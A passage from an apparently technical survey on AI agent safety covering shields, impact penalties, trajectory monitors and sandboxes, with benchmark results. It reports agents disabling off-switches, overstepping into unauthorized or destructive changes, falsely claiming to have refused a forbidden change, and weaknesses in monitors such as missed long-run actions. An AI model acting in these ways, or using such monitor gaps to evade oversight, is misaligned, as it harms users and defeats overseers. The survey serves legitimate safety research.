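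They compared this method with a shield that treats the observed frequencies as exact, on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pac-Man. They collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small and medium samples, the shield based on exact frequencies often missed the required level of safety, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. The cautious shields met the requirement whenever they could be built. Their agents earned less with few samples, but as the samples grew, they came close to the results of a shield with a perfect model. In the harder version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no cautious shield could meet the requirement.

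The evidence for safety comes more from the proof than from these tests. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, and even 15 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 18%. The proof holds only if the designer can sample every action in every relevant state, which usually means having a simulator. Because no number of samples can show that a transition never happens, the designer also has to know which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible one has at least some minimum probability.

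### Can software agents use these checks?

A shield needs only the parts of the state that matter for its rules. This is important for software agents, because their state can include every file, message and web page they can change, and nobody can list all the possible states. Alshiekh and colleagues added a shield to a neural network that played the submarine game Seaquest using images of the screen. The shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up. It prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface, without changing the network's performance.

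A bookkeeping agent could use the same approach to avoid overdrawing a bank account. Suppose the account holds $10,000, and payments totaling $8,000 that can't be canceled will go out on Friday. A check that looks only at the balance right after a payment would approve a new payment of $5,000, because $5,000 would remain, but on Friday the account would be $3,000 short. A better check requires the remaining balance to cover all committed payments, so it allows at most $2,000. The committed payments play the same role as the car's stopping distance. If the bank might also charge up to $50 in fees, the limit drops to $1,950.

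This works only if the check accounts for every commitment. If the agent can also send email, it might accept a supplier's offer and commit the company to another $6,000 without using the payment system. The designer could treat every email as a possible commitment, but the check would then block most of them. Agents that write and run their own code are even harder to check, because no program can determine in every case what another program will do.

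The checks in Reddy and colleagues' airline experiment already used part of the state, but they evaluated each change separately, so they were more like the check on the car's next tenth of a second than the one on its stopping distance.

Reliable backups could serve as the emergency maneuver for some software agents. If someone can always restore a database, the check can allow most edits to it and concentrate on actions that would damage the backup or have effects outside the database, such as payments and emails, which a restore can't undo. When a designer can't bound an action's effects in advance, forecasting the probability of harm may still be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay safe.

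## Should an impact penalty compare the world with its start, with inaction or with the previous step?

In small simulations, it worked best to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for one step, as long as the designer also simulated what followed. If the penalty compares the world with its start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If it compares the world with one where the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own useful work. None of these comparisons caps the total change. If the penalty ignores small changes at each step, the total can grow without limit and the agent is never penalized.

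### What impact penalties are for

The purpose of an impact penalty is to discourage side effects that nobody thought to forbid. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the examples of adding unrequested items to a shopping cart and enrolling in unrequested services, which the criteria for judging a task often leave out. Instead of listing such harms, the designer subtracts a general measure of change from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

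r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline state with which the designer compares the actual state, the function d measures how far apart the two are, and β is the weight of the penalty. The researchers chose a penalty over a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. The reward for the omelette has to be able to outweigh the penalty, but the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase should not.

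### Two ways to measure change

Relative reachability measures how many options the agent has destroyed. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) Then

d(s, s′) = (1 / |S|) · Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

where the sum runs over all |S| states y. Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, which makes four states. From the intact room the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2, and after breaking both it is 3/4. A simpler measure, which asks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, already gives the maximum penalty of 1 for the first vase, so the second costs nothing.

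Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could expect to earn from the i-th of them after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes R(s, a) − λ · penalty / scale, with

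penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Breaking a factory's equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers failed to write down.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas AUP also penalizes gains. This matters if the agent can disable its own off-switch. An agent that stays on loses no options compared with one that is shut down, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hinder changes that people want.

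### Comparing with the starting state

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and doesn't need to touch the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. Suppose the agent loses 15 points for this. It then earns 35 if it leaves the dish alone, but nearly 50 if it knocks the dish off the belt, because it could reverse that change. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent would have a reason to block its customers' payments.

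This baseline works well when only the agent changes anything.

### Comparing with never having acted

In a second example, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the run. Suppose the penalty is 2 points for each step of deviation and the run lasts 20 steps. An agent that rescues the vase at once and keeps it safe earns 50 − 40 = 10 points. If it puts the vase back after two steps and lets it break, it earns about 46.

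Researchers call this offsetting. A bookkeeper with the same penalty might cancel a duplicate payment, collect the reward and then reinstate the payment.

### Comparing with one step of inaction

AUP instead compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. Rescuing the vase then incurs a penalty only once, at the step that earns the reward, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back.

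The new problem is that the penalty can miss delayed effects. Suppose a bookkeeping agent schedules a payment on Monday for Friday, and the penalty compares bank balances. Monday's balance is the same whether or not the agent schedules the payment. On Friday the payment goes out even if the agent does nothing that day, so the baseline includes it too, and the total penalty is zero.

Comparing attainable rewards instead of balances helps only partly. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is one point for each step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, staying on is worth 1 / (1 − γ) = 250 points. But Q(s, ∅) is the value of idling for one step and then doing whatever earns the most auxiliary reward, which here is disabling the switch at the second step. The penalty for disabling it at the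 first step is therefore 1 instead of 250.

The solution is to use rollouts, which are simulations of what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer runs one from the state after the action and one from the state after inaction, then compares them. In the payment example, the balance falls on Friday in the first rollout but not in the second, so the penalty applies on Monday. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps:

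rollout value = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(state after k steps of inaction)

where V is the reachability of some state or the reward attainable from there. A permanent loss that begins after k steps keeps a share γᵏ of its full penalty. With γ = 0.99, that is 96% for a loss four steps away but only 13% for one 200 steps away, so an agent can reduce its penalty by delaying the harm.

### Can small changes add up without limit?

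Suppose each wrong edit changes a ledger by $1,000, and each $1,000 of change adds one point to the penalty. The next table compares three penalties. The first adds up how much each step changes the ledger compared with doing nothing at that step. The second does the same but ignores the first $1,000 of change at every step. The third applies once, to the difference between the final ledger and the one that would exist if the agent had never acted.

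| Run | Change at the end | Summed penalty | Summed, with free allowance | Final-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edits of +$1,000 | $100,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 edits of +$1,000 | $1 million | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 edits, alternately +$1,000 and −$1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 edits of +$1,000, with existing errors growing 5% per step | $2.61 million | 100 | 0 | 2,610 |

If the penalty ignores small changes at each step, the total change can grow forever without being penalized, as with the 1% limit on edits. Penalizing the square of each change has a milder form of this weakness. A single edit of $100,000 would incur a penalty of 10,000 points, but 100 edits of $1,000 would incur 100 points in total, and 1,000 edits of $100 only 10.

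The plain sum rises with every edit, but it doesn't by itself limit the edits. If each edit earns 2 points and adds a penalty of 1, the agent gains from every further edit and has no reason to stop. The sum does restrict an agent whose total reward is limited. If a run can earn at most 50 points, an agent that does at least as well as one that never acts can't incur a penalty above 50, so its edits can add up to at most $50,000. In the last row, however, the ledger can still end up off by much more than that, because the sum leaves out the growth of earlier errors.

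The final-state penalty includes that growth. It misses damage that the agent reverses before the end and effects that come later, such as a payment scheduled for the following week. It is only subtracted from the reward, so it can't stop an agent whose reward keeps growing faster than the penalty. Because it compares the ledger with one the agent never touched, it can still reward offsetting.

Rollouts can connect the two. If the designer follows both futures to the end of the run, an edit with k steps remaining gets a penalty of 1.05ᵏ points, and the penalties for all 100 edits add up to 2,610. This works more generally, by an argument Ross and colleagues used to compare runs in which an expert takes over one step later each time. Here the agent stops acting one step later each time, so the runs range from the one where it never acts to the actual run. The distance between the final states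 of the first and last runs can't exceed the sum of the distances between the final states of neighboring runs. In a predictable environment, a cap on the summed penalty therefore also caps the final change, as long as the rollouts are accurate and reach the end.

Even then, the total penalty may level off. In a room with many vases, each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. With relative reachability, breaking the first vase adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, so the total never reaches 1. If breaking all the vases earns more than β, the penalty won't stop the agent from doing so. AUP avoids this by dividing each step's penalty by what the agent can still achieve. If each of 70 actions removes 1% of the remaining ability, the total penalty is 0.7λ and about half the ability is left. After 700 such actions, the penalty is 7λ and less than 0.1% of the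 ability is left.

### Early tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds with agents that learned over 10,000 episodes. With discounted relative reachability, agents removed the sushi under the starting-state baseline and put the vase back under the baseline of never having acted. They did neither when the baseline was one step of inaction with rollouts. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty's weight by looking at true performance.

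Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet from reaching a person. They used 30 random auxiliary reward functions, although five were enough.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with one step of inaction and rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
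| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

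The results match the reasoning about baselines, but the researchers built each gridworld to show one known failure, so a pass is weak evidence about failures they hadn't thought of.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) gave AUP a harder test in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors and a small disturbance can spread. Agents earned points for building or removing certain patterns but none for leaving green cells alone. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted. AUP used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a small neural network trained to compress images of the game into one number.

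| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Penalty on distance from the start, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

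In the three static tasks, the starting state was a reasonable baseline. When new cells appeared on their own, agents with that baseline wandered without doing the task, while AUP earned 11% more reward than an agent with no penalty. AUP penalized each step and the score measured the final state, so a per-step penalty can greatly reduce the total change. But even in the random task, it left more than a third of the side effects.

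### Side effects of recent agents

Tests of language-model agents mostly compare the agents' changes with what the user authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the permitted changes for each of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, then checks every change an agent makes against that list. Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs overall, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Of the runs counted as successful, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. That figure fell to 4.1% when ambiguous tasks, in which the agent should have asked a question before changing anything, were excluded.

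The software around a model can affect how often an agent oversteps more than the model does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 harmless tasks with opportunities to go too far, such as deleting the only copy of a password file during a cleanup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Instructions also had an effect. In a separate set of 76 tasks in Claude Code, removing a statement of what the user had consented to raised Sonnet's rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. The exact rates are uncertain because about a quarter of the flagged runs that humans checked were false alarms.

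*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared a company database after each run with a fresh copy from before the run. The starting state is a suitable baseline here because only the agent changes the database. Over 2,128 runs with nine models, no model caused damage on the same task every time. Among the model-task pairs that caused damage in the first group of models, a single test run would have missed the damage 80% of the time. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, damaged the database on only one of 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. One family of models made a forbidden change while reporting that it had refused, so checking only the transcript would have counted those runs as safe.

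Human work can also serve as a baseline. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in each agent's patch were unnecessary, and 89% of the unnecessary blocks they examined further changed how the program behaved. By the same test, about 14% of the blocks in human developers' patches were unnecessary, so the agents look less careless against this baseline than their own figures suggest. On a stricter test, which also counted some behavior outside the original tests as necessary, the developers did better by 4.5 percentage points.

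Rates are much higher when researchers search for instructions that cause trouble. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, used a program to reword ordinary requests, up to ten times each, until an agent did something harmful. For operating-system tasks, this succeeded with up to 72.5% of the starting requests for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In one case, an agent that was supposed to set up a restricted account enabled password logins for the whole computer. These results show that such failures are easy to find by searching, but they don't show how often the failures happen in everyday use.

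### Criticisms and replies

Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road, and the car will crash if the agent does nothing. The baseline therefore includes a wrecked car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one for every task. A trusted base policy could supply the default, if one exists. *Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids the question by listing what the user has authorized. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 72 of the 78 changes where the reviewers reached a clear majority. But somebody has to write that list for each task, and impact penalties were supposed to make that unnecessary.

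Both measures also depend on how the designer describes the state. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so shredding a blank sheet of paper halves the number of reachable states just as breaking a vase does. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning from people which states matter. AUP's random goals don't need such weights, but they still depend on the description. When the SafeLife researchers replaced the trained network with a random summary of the image, AUP still halved the side effects in the task with random new cells but reduced them much less in the other tasks.

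The same problem affects measurements. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small models on nine database systems and counted only losses that the system's own recovery tools couldn't undo, much as undiscounted reachability would. On MySQL, agents permanently lost protected data in 15% of trials. But in more than half of the trials with losses across all systems, the agents had lost only a backup copy of one table. Counting only original records reduces MySQL's figure to 7%.

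Computation is another obstacle, because exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which means a trillion values for a million states. AUP needs only one learned function per auxiliary goal, so it could work in SafeLife, which has billions of states. But the SafeLife version used the one-step formula without rollouts, and a designer who wants to catch delayed effects still needs a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

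Finally, the designer has to choose the penalty's weight, λ. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run and with it every auxiliary reward, so the penalty equaled the scale and the net reward for success was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, agents never finished the task, and in SafeLife a large enough weight made them stop moving. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, which works only if that happens before the side effects return.

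## What can a monitor see in a whole trajectory that it cannot see in one step?

A monitor that remembers a trajectory can catch combinations of actions that break a rule, and patterns that are too weak to notice in any single action. If the rule is precise, the monitor often needs only a small memory, and it can still act by blocking one step. Most monitors for language-model agents have no such rule and must judge whether a run looks harmful. In recent tests, these monitors often missed harmful runs, stopped harmless ones or gave little warning.

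### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule meets three conditions:

- Each run complies or fails by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
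- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. The monitor also needs enough memory to recognize a violation and the power to prevent it. The next table applies these conditions to a bookkeeping agent.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the agent? | Reason |
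|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $5,000 in any run | Yes | The monitor keeps a running total |
| Spend at most $5,000 per run on average | No | Whether one run is acceptable depends on the others |
| Pay every invoice eventually | No | The agent could always still pay later |
| Pay every invoice within 30 days | No | The violation is visible, but stopping the agent doesn't stop the clock |
| Leave the books balanced at the end of the run | Not if the agent posts one entry at a time | A transfer takes two entries, and the books don't balance between them |

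A monitor that can delay actions could enforce the last rule. It would hold back the first entry until the agent submits the second, then post both, as databases do with transactions.

Constrained Markov decision processes use limits like the one on average spending. A monitor that sees one run at a time can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a $5,000 limit on every run.

### A rule that needs one bit of memory

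One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. For the bookkeeper, the rule might forbid sending email after reading payroll records. The monitor only has to track whether the agent has read them.

| Has the agent read payroll records? | Next action | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| No | Send an email | Allow it |
| No | Read payroll records | Allow it and change the memory to "yes" |
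| Yes | Send an email | Stop the agent |
| Yes | Anything else | Allow it |

A rule may allow an agent to send an email before it reads certain records but forbid the same email afterwards, so checking the email alone can't enforce the rule. If the state includes whether the agent has read the records, the monitor can check one action at a time.

The rule works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending a message, including putting a salary in a shared folder or a calendar invitation. It also blocks harmless emails to suppliers once the agent has read the records. The aim is to keep payroll data from leaking, but Schneider points out that this isn't a safety property. An email reveals a salary if the agent would have written something different had the salary been different, and a monitor can't tell that from a single run.

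### Weak evidence and false alarms both add up

Suppose an honest bookkeeper rounds up half of all amounts, while a biased one rounds up 60%. A monitor can learn almost nothing from a single rounding. If it flags runs of 100 entries with at least 55 upward roundings, it catches about 87% of biased runs but also flags 18% of honest ones. With a threshold of 220 in 400, it catches about 98% and flags fewer than 3%. The longer record lets the monitor distinguish the two more reliably, but by then the bookkeeper has made 400 entries.

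A monitor that raises an alarm after any suspicious step has the opposite problem. If it wrongly flags each harmless step with probability f, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N steps is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

This is the formula for falling into a trap state, with a false alarm in place of the fatal action.

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
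|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

If errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps will flag about 40% of harmless 50-step runs. To flag only 1% of those runs, it would need an error rate of about 0.02% per step. In practice, the same harmless feature often triggers several false alarms in one run, so fewer runs are flagged than if errors were independent, and designers should measure the rate per run directly.

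Most alarms will be false if harmful runs are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 fifty-step runs are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, it also flags about 3,950 harmless runs, so only one alarm in about 440 is real. If it instead flagged 1% of harmless runs, about one alarm in 12 would be real.

### Forecasting with a model of the agent

A monitor for a language-model agent can judge each action separately, the trajectory so far (the prefix), or the finished trajectory. Judging a prefix can prevent harm that no single action reveals, but the monitor has to forecast what the agent will do.

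*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) makes this forecast with a simple statistical model. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. The system then counts how often the agent moved between these states in recorded runs, and uses the frequencies to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.

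Suppose a robot that is cooking finishes safely at the next step 20% of the time, leaves the kitchen with the stove on 5% of the time, and otherwise keeps cooking. Once it has left, it goes back to cooking 60% of the time and stays away too long 40% of the time. If p is its chance of staying safe while it is cooking and q its chance after it has left, then

p = 0.2 + 0.05q + 0.75p

q = 0.6p

The solution is p = 0.91 and q = 0.55. A monitor that intervenes when the probability falls below 0.7 would let the robot cook but would intervene as soon as the robot left the kitchen, before it had stayed away too long. A shield would check whether the robot could still get back in time, whereas ProbGuard estimates how likely it is to get back in time.

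Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, controlled by neural networks and hand-written rules rather than a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, it always gave a warning beforehand. They measured false alarms on separate, safe runs.

| Warn when the chance of staying safe is below | Shortest warning | Median | Longest | False alarms |
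|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

The longest warnings are of little use because they come from a setting that also flagged every safe run. At the only setting without false alarms, the average warning was under a second in three of the seven scenarios.

They also tested a household agent that used GPT-4o mini. Without a monitor, it behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping it whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe behavior to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%. Adding a warning to its prompt instead reduced unsafe behavior to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%. The warning was a better compromise, although it relies on the agent to respond sensibly.

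The forecast uses only the current abstract state, so it misses any relevant history that the expert left out of that state. Wang and colleagues also learned each model from 30 runs, but they calculate that the driving models would need 185 to 1,016 runs to estimate the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

### Forecasting from a written record

Many kinds of harm don't reduce to a few yes-or-no facts. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can foresee harm from a written list of an agent's actions. Its 1,000 trajectories cover five fields, including academia and cybersecurity, and have 5 to 10 steps each. GPT-5 mini wrote them in pairs. The agents in each pair have the same task, but one also has a hidden unethical aim. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

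The main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Half the trajectories are harmful, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.667. The last column of the table shows what precision would be if only 8% of trajectories were harmful. The benchmark takes the 8% figure from the share of malicious requests that chatbots receive, since nobody has a good estimate for agents' behavior.

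| Monitor | F1 with all the permitted steps | F1 with the first 40% of them | Harmful runs missed | Precision if 8% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.907 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 | 0.258 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | – | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 0.796 | 0.266 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 0.588 | 0.182 | 52.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, a safety classifier | 0.222 | 0.043 | – | – |
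| Flagging everything | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0% | 8% |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 have similar F1 scores but would be useful in different ways. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed nearly a third of harmful runs. Gemma missed fewer, but about two thirds of its alarms would be false at the 8% rate.

Most models did much worse when they saw only the first 40% of the steps. GPT-4o was a puzzling exception, scoring 0.789 on the shorter excerpts and 0.613 on the longer ones. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded annotators with an F1 below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

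A model that has the history may not use it. When the Qwen3 models missed harmful runs, their written reasoning often showed them judging each step in isolation or trusting an action because it followed a formal procedure.

Monitors can also intervene too early. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two points in each of 1,139 trajectories: the first sign of danger and the action that would make harm irreversible. In one example, the first sign is a notice that some files are critical, and the later action is a command to delete them without confirmation. GPT-4o did best of 16 models, but it both intervened between these points and correctly identified the type of risk only 40.7% of the time. It had also produced the first version of the labels, which may have helped it.

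On average, the models stopped 46.6% of runs before the first sign of danger and only 0.4% too late. Some smaller models reacted mainly to alarming words and did much worse when the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. Stopping before any sign of danger may prevent harm in this benchmark, where every run becomes dangerous, but elsewhere it would interrupt many harmless runs.

### Reading a model's internal states

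Most safety classifiers write a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, instead use the internal states of a language model that reads the agent's transcript. Their detector, TACIT, turns these states into a list of numbers x. Its simplest version then calculates

probability of harm = σ(u · x + c)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the weights u and the constant c come from training on labeled trajectories. The language model itself doesn't change. It is separate from the agent, so TACIT doesn't need access to the agent's own internal states.

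To test what existing classifiers miss, Jiao and Anderson used 180 pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions. The trajectories in each pair differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. In one unsafe version, for example, nothing showed which field was for the username and which was for the password. The classifiers' verdicts ranked the unsafe version as riskier no more often than chance. But a simple measurement of the classifiers' internal states ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly. The models had therefore encoded the difference without using it in their verdicts.

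Across six sets of finished trajectories, the best version of TACIT had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs) of 86.2%, compared with 62.3% for the best existing classifier. On sets it had not trained on, its lead was smaller, at 65.7% to 61.1%. Much of its advantage therefore came from training on trajectories like those in the test.

TACIT can also score a prefix, but Jiao and Anderson demonstrated this on only two trajectories and didn't measure lead time more widely. In the first, a user asked for a note that contained a hidden instruction to email private data. The score jumped from 0.31 to 0.98 when the agent searched for the note, before it sent anything. In the second, an agent changed a patient's implant settings without permission. The score was already 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had done anything. Similar requests can end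 in a proper refusal, so a fixed threshold could stop an agent that was about to behave correctly.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compares how often models help with the same harmful aims when asked in a single request or over a conversation with a simulated user. In conversation, the rate rose from 9.8% to 86.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from zero to 14.4% for GPT-5 mini. Tests of single requests can therefore greatly underestimate misuse.

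Their monitor, TrajSafe, reads the conversation before each reply and can advise the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, change direction or refuse. It can also do nothing. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Monitor | Malicious conversations with harmful help | Harmless conversations with a needless refusal | Extra time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% | – |
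| GPT-oss-safeguard, checking requests | 29.5% | 55.5% | 90% |
| TrajSafe | 9.8% | 11.6% | 34% |

GPT-oss-safeguard also saw the whole conversation, so memory alone can't explain the difference. TrajSafe's training rewarded it for preventing harm and for leaving harmless conversations alone, and it had milder options than refusal. It intervened in 5.4% of turns in harmless conversations, but needless refusals rose by only 2.7 percentage points. A false alarm matters less when it leads to a question instead of a shutdown. But real users may behave differently from the simulated ones, especially if they are trying to evade the monitor.

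### The costs of judging a whole trajectory

A judgment of the finished run comes too late to prevent harm. On *PreAct-Bench*, Gemma 3 27B recognized nearly every harmful trajectory once it could see the openly unethical steps, but in a real run the agent would already have taken them. A late judgment is still useful if someone can undo the damage or has to decide whether to keep using the agent.

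Long runs also take a lot of compute to read. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, reading the finished run once takes 50,000 tokens, but rereading the whole prefix after every step takes 1,275,000. A detector like TACIT can avoid most of this rereading by reusing the internal states that the model has already computed for earlier text, since later text doesn't change them. Detectors can still miss parts of long runs. In Jiao and Anderson's tests, the detectors read at most 16,384 tokens and skipped the middle of longer trajectories, where a decisive action could have been.

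Judging whether a trajectory is safe is difficult even with the full record. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models reached an F1 of only 76.7% when classifying complete trajectories as safe or unsafe.

An "unsafe" label for a whole run also doesn't show where the monitor should have intervened. *StepSafe* (2026) argues that monitors need labels for individual steps, but notes that harmless steps so outnumber unsafe ones that they can dominate training. Its solution includes teaching the monitor with rules drawn from the monitor's false alarms.

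Labeling steps works well when one large error causes most of the damage, as in most of DELEGATE-52's losses, but less well when the damage builds up over many small actions. If 70 edits each raise a balance by 1%, no single edit is faulty. The designer can still limit the total change. With a 5% limit, a monitor that keeps a running total would block the fifth edit.

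## What does a sandbox limit, and what does it leave open?

A sandbox is an environment that the operating system separates from the rest of a computer. An agent inside it can't change the files, accounts or networks outside unless someone has left a channel open to them. The sandbox therefore limits which outside states the agent can bring about, but it doesn't limit what happens to the work inside it or what the agent does through open channels.

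Permission prompts and tool rules limit single actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of file mishaps, gives the example of a prompt asking to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A sandbox instead restricts the program while it runs, so the code can't change protected files whatever it does.

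A sandbox still works by checking each operation, such as opening a file or a network connection. These checks are enough to protect what is outside the sandbox because a program can change it only through such operations, and a refused operation changes nothing there. The states in which the agent has changed nothing outside therefore form an invariant set, and the designer doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

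### The parts of a sandbox

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox for the short programs that agents run on developers' computers. It has four main parts.

| Part | What the designer sets | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| File access | Which folders programs may read and which they may change | Make any change in a writable folder |
| Network access | Which destinations programs may contact and, for web traffic, which kinds of request they may send | Misuse a permitted destination |
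| Process isolation | Which operating-system functions programs may use, and which other programs they may communicate with | Start more programs under the same limits |
| Resource limits | Memory, processor time, and the number of processes and open files | Waste anything within the limits |

In Sandlock, the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces rules that never change during a run. A separate supervisor program handles decisions that depend on what the agent is doing. For example, it can allow network access while the agent installs software and withdraw it before the agent runs the tests. If neither can reliably determine whether to allow an operation, Sandlock blocks it.

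Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different limits. A bookkeeping agent's first stage could read payroll records without network access and pass a total to a second stage, which could send email but not open the records. This separates the two permissions but doesn't check what passes between the stages. If the first stage passes individual salaries instead of a total, the second can email them.

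These limits slow an agent very little. Starting a program takes about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock, compared with about 300 in Docker, a common tool for isolating software. An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute would spend 0.2 seconds of that minute waiting instead of 9. The database program Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as without it, while Docker slowed it by about a quarter. Network messages that the supervisor had to check took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for a language model.

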